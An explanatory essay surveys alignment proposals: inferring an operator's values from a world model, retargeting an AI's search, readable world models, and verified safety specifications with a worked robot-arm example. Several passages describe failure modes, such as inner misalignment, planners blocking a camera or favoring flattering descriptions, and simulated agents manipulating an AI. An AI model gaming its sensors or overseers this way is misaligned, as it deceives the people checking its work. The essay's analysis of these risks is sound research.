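The design is for an agent whose world model and planner are separate, like a much larger version of the game-playing program EfficientZero. The agent serves one person, the operator.

1. Engineers train the world model only to predict observations.
2. One program searches the model for agents, and another recognises the operator among them. Together they give probabilities for the policies she might be following.
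3. A third program converts these into probabilities for her possible utility functions, which score sequences of latent states.
4. Once the estimate is good enough, the engineers attach a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results score well.
5. Training continues, and a better world model gives a better estimate of her values.

The operator never labels a state or presses a reward button, so the agent has no feedback channel to tamper with.

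### Weighing the candidates

A utility function is a good candidate if it is simple and the operator's policy serves it much better than chance. To measure how well her policy π serves a function U, Gillen and colleagues use an intelligence score from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). With logarithms to base 2, it is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[ V(π′) ≥ V(π) ],

where V(π) is the expected utility of π according to U, and π′ is a random policy. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as hers, g is 10. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Each candidate then gets the weight

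2^(g − K(U)),

and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Suppose there are three candidates for the tenant:

| Candidate goal | g | Bits | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room near 21 °C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 57% |
| Keep the window open | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Value every outcome equally | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |

Every policy scores the same under the constant utility function, so its g is 0. The function ranks second only because it is so short. If the planner averages the three functions, the constant one adds the same amount to every plan, so the choice depends only on the other two, which are weighted four to one.

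That ratio is meaningful only if both functions use the same scale. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change which policies do better, so g stays the same, but the function then dominates the average. Someone therefore has to choose a common scale.

A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* points out another danger in averaging. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tenant wants her window sealed for good. Sealing it is worth 100 if she does and −100 if she doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Sealing it now has an expected value of 20, while asking first and doing what she says has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. But a planner that has stored the average as its permanent objective will score a sealed window at 20 even after she says yes, so it values asking at 0.6 × 20 = 12 and seals the window without asking. To avoid this, the planner must reweight the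 candidate objectives using the evidence it would have in each predicted future.

The probabilities also depend on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose the operator makes n yes-or-no choices and a random policy flips a fair coin for each. Consider a copying utility function, which gives 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else. Only one policy in 2ⁿ matches hers, so g = n. If her policy takes k bits to describe, this function's weight is about 2^(n − k). When she makes mistakes at a steady rate, the sensible candidates lose weight relative to the copying function with every choice, and it eventually outweighs them. An AI that adopted it would imitate the operator, including her mistakes.

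Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing random policies from a distribution that favors simple ones. A random policy then matches hers with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so the copying function has a weight of about 1 however many choices she makes. But a commenter on Kosoy's *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023) explains that this also limits the weight of a superb agent. A program that maximises U by brute-force search is only slightly longer than U itself, say by c bits. It will appear among the random policies often enough to limit g to about K(U) + c, so even a superb agent can't get a weight above 2ᶜ. Kosoy replied that a realistic score would also have to count computing time, because brute-force search has a short description but takes impractically long to run.

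### How to tell which computations are running

To score agents, an AI first needs a list of them. Kosoy's theory provides one in principle by treating agents as programs and determining which programs the universe runs. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she described infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. The learner works with a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to its members, which is known as Knightian uncertainty.

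In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program. (No agent has the computing power to work out every program's output, so these are uncertain too.) Roughly speaking, the universe runs a program if the state of the physical world determines the program's output. Suppose the heated room's thermostat runs a program p, while q computes a remote binary digit of π that nobody has ever looked up. The agent considers these combinations possible:

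| Heater | Output of p | Output of q |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 or 1 |

If p had a different output, the heater would be in a different state, so the room runs p. A different output from q would change nothing, so the room does not run q. The test works only for programs whose output the agent is unsure of. Kosoy notes that the universe always counts as running 2 + 2, because no possible world contains a different result. With ordinary probabilities instead of Knightian uncertainty, almost every program would count as running.

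The tenant is also a program in this sense, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. An AI could in principle compute g for every running program and keep those that serve some simple utility function well.

The theory also addresses the ontological crises that de Blanc described. Kosoy and Appel define utility over the computations that the universe runs, not over physical states, so an agent can replace its model of physics and keep its goal. For an agent that makes diamonds, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics that defines diamond.

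This approach puts a strange constraint on values, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, that running more computations can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing both must be at least as good as seeing one, and seeing neither must be the worst outcome. The principle also implies that for a selfish agent, nothing can be worse than death. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and when a reader asked how the theory could model them, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She later added a note to *The learning-theoretic agenda* reporting a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

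Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, argues that the test finds the computations the world has information about, which are not always the ones it runs. Suppose one program tries to prove that a formal system is consistent, and another tries to prove that it is inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Even if the universe runs only one of them, a different output from the other would imply a different physical world, so the test counts both as running. Soto thinks fixing this would take a theoretical breakthrough.

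### Separating values from mistakes

Even a perfect prediction of everything the tenant would do is not enough to determine her values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns R into a policy, p(R) = π. An observer who knows the policy and the environment completely still cannot work back to R from these alone, because any R is consistent with π when paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

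Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. All four of these accounts predict exactly the same behavior from the tenant:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Her comfort | Pursues reward, with human biases |
| Her discomfort | Avoids reward, with the same biases |
| Zero for everything | Ignores reward and follows π |
| 1 for each action that π prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

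The discomfort account is only a few bits longer than the comfort account, because it reverses two signs. The last two accounts need little beyond π itself. The comfort account must also specify exactly which of her actions are mistakes, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate accounts are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this with qualitative arguments. An AI that doesn't know R can't rule out a reward function under which its policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

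Gillen and colleagues respond that, besides favoring simplicity, their method assumes the operator is good at getting what she wants. This assumption is enough to separate comfort from discomfort. If only one random policy in 1,024 serves her comfort as well as her own policy does, at least 1,023 in 1,024 serve her discomfort as well as hers does. Discomfort then has a g of about 0.001 and, with a length of 11 bits, a weight of about 0.0005, compared with 1 for comfort.

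The response is consistent with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behavior can establish it, and they conclude that some such assumption is necessary. The disagreement is over whether competence is the right assumption.

Gillen and colleagues expect the operator's mistakes to show up as a lower g, because writing them into the utility function as exceptions would take extra bits. This is plausible for occasional slips but harder to defend for a systematic bias. Suppose the tenant forgets to close the window on every frosty morning, and the exception "but let the room go cold on frosty mornings" takes 8 bits. If each such morning raises g by one bit for the utility function with the exception, then from the ninth morning the calculation will favor the conclusion that she wants a cold room. But as Armstrong and Mindermann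 note, failing to achieve something doesn't imply wanting to fail. Drawing random policies from simple ones would limit the gain in g, because a simple policy can have the same habit.

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions. But they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Charlie Steiner suggests in a comment on the proposal that an AI should model people as they want to be modelled, so that the preferences it infers also affect how it interprets those people. He has not found a way to formalise this.

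Some critics object that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned is already treating people as having more or less well-defined values. She compares this to talking about the sun's center of mass, which is useful even though it isn't clear exactly which particles belong to the sun. She accepts that the theory may have to be extended for people whose preferences change over time.

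### Values that leave no trace

Because the operator cannot influence some strangers, her concern for them affects neither her choices nor g. But a term for their happiness makes her utility function longer. If the term takes 20 bits, the function's weight falls by a factor of about a million, and the inferred utility function gives their happiness no value.

Hypothetical choices help here, because the model can predict what she would do if she were able to help them. The score would then have to average over environments in which she can help. Gillen and colleagues are unsure which environments to include. If they use the AI's current beliefs about the world, some tests begin with the operator about to die. If they favor simple environments, most of the weight goes to unrealistically simple worlds. The model must also predict her correctly in situations unlike any in its training data.

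Perfect rationality would not remove the ambiguity. Kosoy had conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be locally equivalent, meaning that they differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A reader's question led her to a counterexample. If two functions differ only after an action the agent never takes, the same policy can be ideal for both. She proposed repairs to the conjecture, and another reader then described a case where always taking the same action is ideal for two functions that are not equivalent.

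Kosoy identifies a further tension. The AI is supposed to pursue a person's goals better than they do, but it can infer their utility function precisely only if their g is extremely high, and then their policy is already almost optimal and leaves little to improve. If their g is modest, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of better planning. Kosoy's preferred solution is to give the AI more computing power than the person has, so that it can improve even on someone who does as well as their own limits allow.

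### Picking out one person

The thermostat in the tenant's room also has something like a goal. If it has a g of 9 for a 4-bit goal, its g − K(U) is 5, compared with 0 for the tenant's goal of keeping the room near 21 °C. Gillen and colleagues warn that the search could find chess programs, thermometers or even evolution, many of them with higher scores and simpler goals than a person.

PreDCA narrows the search to agents that caused the AI to exist, meaning that it would not exist if they had acted differently. This rules out the thermostat but may leave many people. Kosoy's 2023 version, Physicalist Superimitation, has the AI start up in a room where it and the user can observe each other. The tight causal loop between them distinguishes her from everyone else. The AI infers her values from the program she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing her later.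 The designers would have to make sure that no other agent is in the room.

Agents that exist only in the AI's hypotheses are harder to exclude. Kosoy and Appel describe a hypothetical superintelligence that simulates the AI's surroundings. If the simulation is simpler to describe than the real world, the AI may come to believe it is in the simulation and act as the simulator wants. They argue that most of this danger comes from hypotheses that treat the AI as the center of the world, which their theory avoids. Soto is less optimistic because the AI must search an enormous space of hypotheses, and some of the simulators in it could resemble humans closely enough to pass any test for identifying the user.

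In a neural network, the problem arises even earlier, in computing g. This requires replacing the operator's policy inside the model with random ones and predicting what would happen. That is easy in a simulator with a separate module for each agent, but nobody knows how to find the part of a trained network that computes one person's decisions. Gillen and colleagues mention searching over subnetworks or pairs of regions in the activations, but say that neither is practical. They also suggest designing the network to represent agents in an identifiable way, or looking for people among its natural abstractions.

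One commenter asked why anyone who could extract a person's complete policy from a network would need the mathematics to find her preferences. The reply was that the score depends only on what a computation achieves, so it should work even if the network represents people in a way no human would recognise, and even if most of the computations on the list are not agents. This is a good reason to use the score, but using it still requires someone to produce the list.

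### The authors' doubts and later work

Gillen and colleagues tested the calculation on a toy example with a few utility functions, policies and environments. The agent was already separate from its environment there, so they did not have to find the agent.

They published their doubts along with the proposal. Gillen had come to think that the main problem was inner misalignment, in which a learned part of the system acquires a goal of its own. This could happen in the shortcuts that speed up the planner, or in the world model, which has to represent agents anyway. He also thought the key difficulty in implementing the design was finding and replacing agents inside the model. One co-author now doubted that systems with a separate planner would lead to general AI, and expected powerful search to be learned within a single network. Another wanted more experiments that would carry over to neural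 networks and considered the choice of priors a serious problem.

A model can predict a person without reproducing how she thinks. Gillen later wrote in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that an accurate simulation of a person's thinking would have that person's goals, but that language model developers aren't trying to build one. He expects that building one would mean giving up a lot of competence.

In 2023, Kosoy described Physicalist Superimitation as still informal. She has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. The recent papers she lists are about online learning and regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than the best available strategy. They are part of the foundations she wants to build before trying to prove that such an AI would be aligned.

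Work on toy planning problems has made more concrete progress by using what a person expects to happen as evidence of what she wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine someone who asks a robot for tea and suggests a plan: climb a ladder, fetch the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders. It can still simulate the plan in its model of her beliefs and see what result she expects. Her true goal G* then lies between what she said and what she expects:

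stated goal ⊆ G* ⊆ expected final state.

If the expected state contains two extra facts, that the tea is made from good leaves and that the robot used the ladder, there are four possible goals. The robot can ask about each fact. Asking "Is tea all you want?" would not work, because she leaves out details she takes for granted.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea when the robot doesn't know exactly what the person believes. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She wants to see the city center but doesn't say so, because she thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the center. The robot knows about the metro, which would bypass both. It lists every place the tourist might think is unavoidable and looks for a route that visits them all. If there is one, it doesn't need to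 ask her anything. If a closed road makes the river crossing impossible, it asks whether she cares about the crossing. Tulli and colleagues proved that asking first about the places the robot can't reach minimizes the expected number of questions.

The robot never has to decide which of the tourist's choices are mistakes, because she tells it what she wants. But the method assumes that she answers truthfully and that she and the robot describe the world using the same states.

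## Choosing or writing the objective in a model people can read

Unlike the tourist and her robot, people and a learned world model don't start with a shared vocabulary. If people could read the model, they could choose the variable they meant or write a rule that combines several. They would not have to infer an objective from someone's behavior.

### Retargeting an AI's own search

Wentworth suggests a method he calls retargeting the search. A designer would find the process an AI uses to search for plans, find the AI's representation of what she wants, and make that representation the target of the search. The AI may run the same search many times on smaller problems, such as opening a cupboard to fetch a cup, so the designer would change only the outermost search and leave the AI free to choose its own subgoals.

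The proposal assumes that the AI has a general search process separate from any particular goal, and that people can recognise the concept they want among the AI's concepts.

The search process may not exist in that form. Searching through huge numbers of plans is inefficient, and training favors efficient computation. An AI might compare only ten plans, and most of its skill might lie in the habits that suggested those ten. If none of them serves the new goal, changing how the AI chooses among them achieves little. The habits can also be specific to one goal. A chess program searches, but it also relies on rules for estimating who is winning and on stored solutions to endgames. An engineer who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could reuse the search algorithm but would have to replace most of the rest.

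Some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is still a rough guide to whichever exit the designer picks. People also switch between unfamiliar tasks without separate training for each, so they must have something like a retargetable search, though it may not sit in one place where an engineer could redirect it.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth focuses on the other assumption. Researchers can already edit a language model's knowledge by adding a small correction to the weights that seem to represent it. He considers such edits unreliable because the parts they change usually represent several unrelated things at once. He thinks researchers decide too early that the natural units are single neurons or directions in activation space, instead of discovering what they are.

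The match between concepts does not have to be exact. Suppose the target U′ that the designer finds differs from the intended utility U by at most ε for every outcome. If x′ is the best outcome according to U′ and x* is the best according to U, then

U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI loses at most 0.1, however hard it searches. But this bound holds only if the error is that small everywhere, including the unusual regions that a powerful search may reach, as it can with a probe. So the designer needs to know how the concept behaves in situations that nobody has seen.

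### Reading the model without reading the agent

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that people may not need to understand any part of an AI except its world model. Ruthenis imagines tools that reveal everything in the world model but nothing about the AI's plans, habits or values. Designers could use what they read to retrain the AI toward the variable they want. Or they could keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search algorithm for it by hand. Training a new policy would also get rid of any unwanted goals the original AI had acquired.

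He expects the world model to be the most readable part because so many other parts have to use it. Any fact might matter to a plan, so the planner needs access to all of them. Habits rely on each concept keeping the same format from one day to the next. These demands favor a stable, uniform format, and someone who worked out that format could read the whole model. Only a habit's inputs and outputs need to be in the shared format, so its internal workings can be disorganized.

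Ruthenis also discusses evidence against this picture. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to questions about the tower then matched the edit, but its text about Rome did not mention the tower. If the model stored all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have affected both. Ruthenis suspects that either researchers have missed an existing unified world model or one appears only in more capable systems. The first explanation is testable, but the experiment counts against his view until someone finds the unified model.

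Several commenters doubted that a readable model would contain the right goals. One was very optimistic about finding chairs in a model but very pessimistic about finding human values. He argued that many methods seem adequate for locating objects, but that inverse reinforcement learning, the best method he knew of for values, leaves too much undetermined. Another commenter pointed out that, depending on its training, a model may contain several variables that roughly match a human concept and lack others, and reading the model will not supply a missing one. A third wanted a less ambitious target than human values: "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings".

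### Building a world model on its own

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes building a readable world model directly, without an agent attached. The model would resemble an enormous but well-organised computer program. He compares reading it to understanding a complex codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

His method is compression. A computer would look for the shortest program that exactly reproduces a large body of data, written in a language people can already read, such as Python. Repeating information would make the program longer. Suppose that describing a dog takes 1,000 bits, of which 900 are the same for every dog. Describing 1,000 dogs separately takes a million bits. Describing what they share once, then how each one differs, takes 900 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,900 bits. The shortest program therefore stores information that many things share in general variables,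 much as natural latents collect what different observations have in common.

If Python is a poor language for describing the world, the compression process might define a better one that people don't know. Ruthenis expects that definition to be readable too, because opaque definitions are long. Defining the language with a neural network of a million 16-bit parameters would add 16 million bits. A chain of short definitions, each using the ones before it, should add far fewer if the world has the structure he thinks it has. Short programs can still be hard to read, and he expects some cryptic space-saving tricks.

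One unsolved part is recognising the same thing in different places. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, a pattern called a glider moves, so no fixed group of cells corresponds to it. A program needs many examples of gliders to learn the concept, but it can't pick out those examples without already having the concept. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for solving this circular problem, but he thinks the whole project might take three to five years.

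A researcher in program induction, the study of how to infer programs from data, replied that the plan requires a major revolution in that field. He did not see what advantage Ruthenis had over people who have studied hierarchical representations for decades. Ruthenis answered that different tools can make a hard problem much easier, but offered to give his detailed reasons only in private. The published agenda is a research direction and does not yet include a method that others can test.

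Another commenter argued that a good world model needs an agent to build it, because there is no end of things to learn, even about wrinkles in shirts, and only something with goals can judge which facts are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people can make this judgment by choosing the data. Others worried that someone would attach a planner to any model that could predict the world that well. Ruthenis agreed, and said he would share the most powerful compression algorithms only with people he trusted.

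The most important doubt for stating objectives is that a model may have to simulate intelligent agents to predict a world that contains them, and a simulated agent might try to influence whoever reads the results. Ruthenis's simplest remedy is to leave agents out of the data and only model subjects such as biology or physics. This could suit some of his purposes, such as finding medical ways to increase human intelligence. But a model without people has no variable for the tenant's comfort, so nobody could use it to write a goal about her.

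### A model, a specification and a verifier

A readable model can also be used to check an AI's plans instead of directing them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three components:

- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification φ gives each combination of policy π and model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no collision occurs.
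- A verifier calculates φ(π, m), or proves a bound on it.

The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier's result is acceptable, for instance a probability of at least 0.999. The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty is Knightian, and the verifier must account for every distribution in the set.

People need to understand only the world model and the specification, not the AI that produces the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be easier than understanding the policy itself in many domains. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Without a world model, a verifier could check that a robot's motor commands stay within limits, but not what those commands would do to someone in the room.

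"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. An ordinary learned simulator, roughly what the planners built on V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel use, ranks near the bottom among world models because people can't inspect its assumptions. Learned causal models that researchers can test against scientific ones rank higher, followed by causal models that experts have fully audited. Models proven to be correct simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top.

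Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI can carry out dangerous, complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. The third reply is the weakest, because the AI's own model could be accurate and still be impossible for people to audit.

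### Two metres from a moving arm

Suppose a factory wants a guarantee that no person is within two metres of a robot arm while it moves. As a specification over the states of a world model, this is

at every moment: if speed(arm) > 0, then distance(p, arm) ≥ 2 m for every person p.

The model includes four assumptions. People move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the arm at no more than 1. Ten times a second, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, with an error of at most 0.1 metres. The arm stops within 0.4 seconds of a command to halt.

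A controller can meet the specification by moving the arm only while the latest reading is at least 3.6 metres. When the reading is 3.6 metres, the true distance is at least 3.5 metres. The next reading arrives 0.1 seconds later, and if it is below 3.6 metres, the arm stops within a further 0.4 seconds. In those 0.5 seconds, the person and the arm can approach each other by at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres, which leaves them at least 2 metres apart.

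This proof covers every route a person could take, including a stumble or a deliberate run at the arm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way, by giving the model a set of possible behaviors and checking all of them. The verifier doesn't need a prediction of what anyone will do or information about what they want. It can also accept any plan for the arm that obeys the halting rule, however the AI produced it.

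The proof is about the model, though, and the factory cares about the room:

| What happens in the room | Assumption that fails | Smallest distance while the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs straight at the arm at 2 m/s | None | 2.0 m |
| Someone drives a forklift at it at 5 m/s | People's top speed | 0.5 m |
| The software mistakes a crouching worker for a box | What counts as a person | Could be 0 |
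| The camera freezes on a picture of an empty room | The sensor's accuracy | Could be 0 |
| The arm throws a box at someone 4 metres away | None | 4.0 m |

"Person" is the hardest word in the specification. A neural network would probably decide which objects in the camera image are people. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of specifications includes this combination of explicit logic and some terms that depend on learned components. Even if the logic is perfect, the network can miss the crouching worker. A cautious designer could count every warm or moving object as a person. The arm would then stop for cats too, which would waste time but not hurt anyone.

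Only the assumption about measurement error connects the sensor readings to the real distance. If the camera freezes, that assumption fails, and someone can be standing next to the moving arm while the proof is still valid for the model. The SmartVault's hacked camera caused the same problem, but here the designers have written down the assumption that fails.

They can also replace it with a safer one. For example, the model could allow for a person standing anywhere the sensors can't see, so the arm would have to stop whenever boxes blocked the camera. This would also keep a planner that maximizes the number of boxes moved from gaining by stacking some of them in front of the camera.

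Small errors in the model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability for the whole shift is only 75%. If ε is one in 100 million, it is 99.7%. The proof doesn't help estimate ε, which has to come from tests and experience.

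Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system as it runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. For the arm this usually means stopping, although stopping could be dangerous if the arm is holding a heavy load above someone.

In the thrown-box example, the specification itself fails. Every assumption holds and so does the two-metre rule, but someone gets hurt because the rule doesn't cover thrown objects.

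### Turning a specification into a reward

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI learns its policy. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, wants the specification to guide learning as well. In his example, a formula requires an agent to eventually deliver a package in a warehouse while always avoiding collisions. Software would turn the formula into a reward model. As the agent learned from the reward, it would also learn a simplified model of the warehouse (an abstraction) that a verifier could analyse. The verifier would reject risky changes to the policy and have the agent collect more data where its guarantees were weak.

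The guarantee would depend on the abstraction error, which measures how much the simplified model's behavior differs from the real environment's. Suppose the agent has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to treat such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough data. This would help in unfamiliar places if the error estimate is reliable there, but he notes that current estimates often assume the agent has already explored everything.

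Translating a formula into a reward can also change its meaning. Delgrange says that learning from standard temporal logic is intractable in general, and favors logics that discount later events. If the discount is 1% per step, a collision 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. "Always avoid collisions" then means something closer to "avoid collisions, especially soon". The verifier should therefore probably still check the original formula.

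For new situations, Delgrange would have a language model write candidate specifications, along with small programs that serve as world models. A verifier would check the programs against the specifications and return any counterexamples. If, for example, a blocked corridor made the original task impossible, the language model would revise the specification. The verifier could show that a plan satisfies the revised specification, but not that the revision still expresses what the warehouse's owner wants. Parts of the scheme exist, but the paper is a research proposal and does not test them all together.

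### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme is due to end in late 2027, but it has dropped much of this plan.

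ARIA first cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities this part was meant to develop. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. It had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers instead of a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

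Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on open-source tools for AI-assisted proof and their use in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, several teams are still developing formal languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Other projects have closed, including Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety.

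The current call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the autumn deadline and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants. Here, the world model describes how a program runs and what an attacker can do. Engineers can define both exactly, which they can't do for a crouching worker in a camera image. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems, but the programme's first demonstrations will not test a learned model of the physical world.

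Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. As this happens, more of the remaining risk lies in the proofs' assumptions. Ammann says in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it remains hard to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

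### Are limits easier to state than goals?

The two-metre rule is short and doesn't mention what the factory should produce. Engineers routinely write such limits for robots, drones and medical devices. If safety limits are generally easier to state than positive goals, designers could put firm limits on an AI and worry less about an imperfect goal.

An AI can satisfy a limit completely. Once everyone is two metres away, moving them to ten metres scores no better, so the specification doesn't push the AI toward extremes. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications for this reason. Designers can also err on the safe side by making a limit stricter than necessary, as with the arm that stops for cats, but with a positive goal there is often no equally safe way to be wrong.

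Some limits also hold up under heavy pressure. Wentworth gives the example of equipment that might leak secrets through a radio signal. If the secret and the signal have zero mutual information, a measure of everything one variable reveals about another, no adversary who has only the signal can learn anything about the secret. Requiring zero correlation is weaker. If the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is X², the correlation is zero, but the signal still reveals whether X is 0.

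But an arm that never moves also satisfies the two-metre rule. To be useful, the arm also needs a goal, and a planner will use any action that serves the goal and stays within the limits. If throwing boxes is the quickest way to move them, a rule about distance won't prevent it. Designers can add a rule against throwing, but only if they anticipate the problem. Doing nothing can also be an unsafe default, because switching off a car's controller on a motorway could kill the passengers.

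A general rule against harm would cover dangers that nobody listed, but it is much harder to write. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the tenant's comfort runs from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.7. If an AI turns down her heating and her comfort drops from 0.8 to 0.5, it has harmed her. If the default were 0.4, the same action would not count as harm.

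To apply this rule, someone has to supply the default, a utility for each outcome, and a model of what would have happened otherwise. A general limit on harm therefore needs much of the same information about people's values as a positive goal does. The two-metre rule does not need that information because someone has already decided that distance is what matters.

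## Stating goals in words to a model that understands them

Language models already contain much of the information about people's values that a general rule against harm would need. An engineer who tells a model to keep a tenant comfortable doesn't have to define comfort or choose a default level for it. If the tenant has the flu and the engineer asks whether to turn down the heating, the model will answer no, even though nobody wrote a rule about flu. Perhaps an engineer could state a goal in a sentence and rely on the model's understanding for the rest.

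### Asking a model what is good

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models weaken an older worry about specifying values, which was that writing down everything people care about seemed hopeless. Researchers at MIRI used to illustrate that worry with stories about magic. In one, a man asks a genie to move his mother further from the center of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In another, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Both instructions leave out nearly everything else the speaker cares about.

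Barnett distinguished specifying human values from both representing them and pursuing them. People have a specification if they can get a machine to tell them how good any outcome is. An AI could understand people's values without giving them a specification, because it might lie or refuse to answer. Barnett read MIRI's earlier writing as predicting that specification and pursuit would both be hard. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had come close to solving specification, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person and give its judgments in plain text. A designer could soon show such a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as the value function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people.

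Barnett uses the story of the burning building to argue that an average person's judgment is a high enough standard, even for a machine that searches millions of plans. The wish fails because it leaves out judgments the speaker himself would make, such as that his mother should be unhurt, and a machine that can make those judgments has what the wish lacked.

Stating a goal in words also avoids the search for the right variable. Singh needed labeled images to find the dot's position in a latent state, but a question about comfort can just use the word "comfort". However, the model rates a description of an outcome, and something has to produce that description. In the SmartVault, a language model would rate "a thief took the diamond and hacked the camera" as bad and "the camera shows the diamond in place" as good, although both could describe the same plan. Asking a model what is good therefore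 doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A planner that searches for plans with highly rated descriptions will also favor plans whose descriptions are flattering.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he thought the hard part was giving an AI a particular preference. He had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The two heating agents with opposite utility functions, for example, both represent what the tenant wants but differ in what they prefer. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one.

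Another commenter restated the dispute in terms of how much information designers must supply. If a system contains a language model, a short piece of code can query it about what is good, so designers no longer have to convey all of human values bit by bit. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, while a built-in language model could draw on the AI's world model at every decision. That is a real advantage, but it only makes good advice available and doesn't ensure that the AI follows it.

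A good world model makes wrong goals easier to describe, as well as right ones. One commenter argues that a goal's complexity should be measured relative to a system that already has the world model. Suppose such a system needs 20 bits to specify "what is good for the tenant" and 18 to specify "what the tenant will approve of". If both goals fit the data equally well, then under a prior that halves with each extra bit, training is four times as likely to produce the second.

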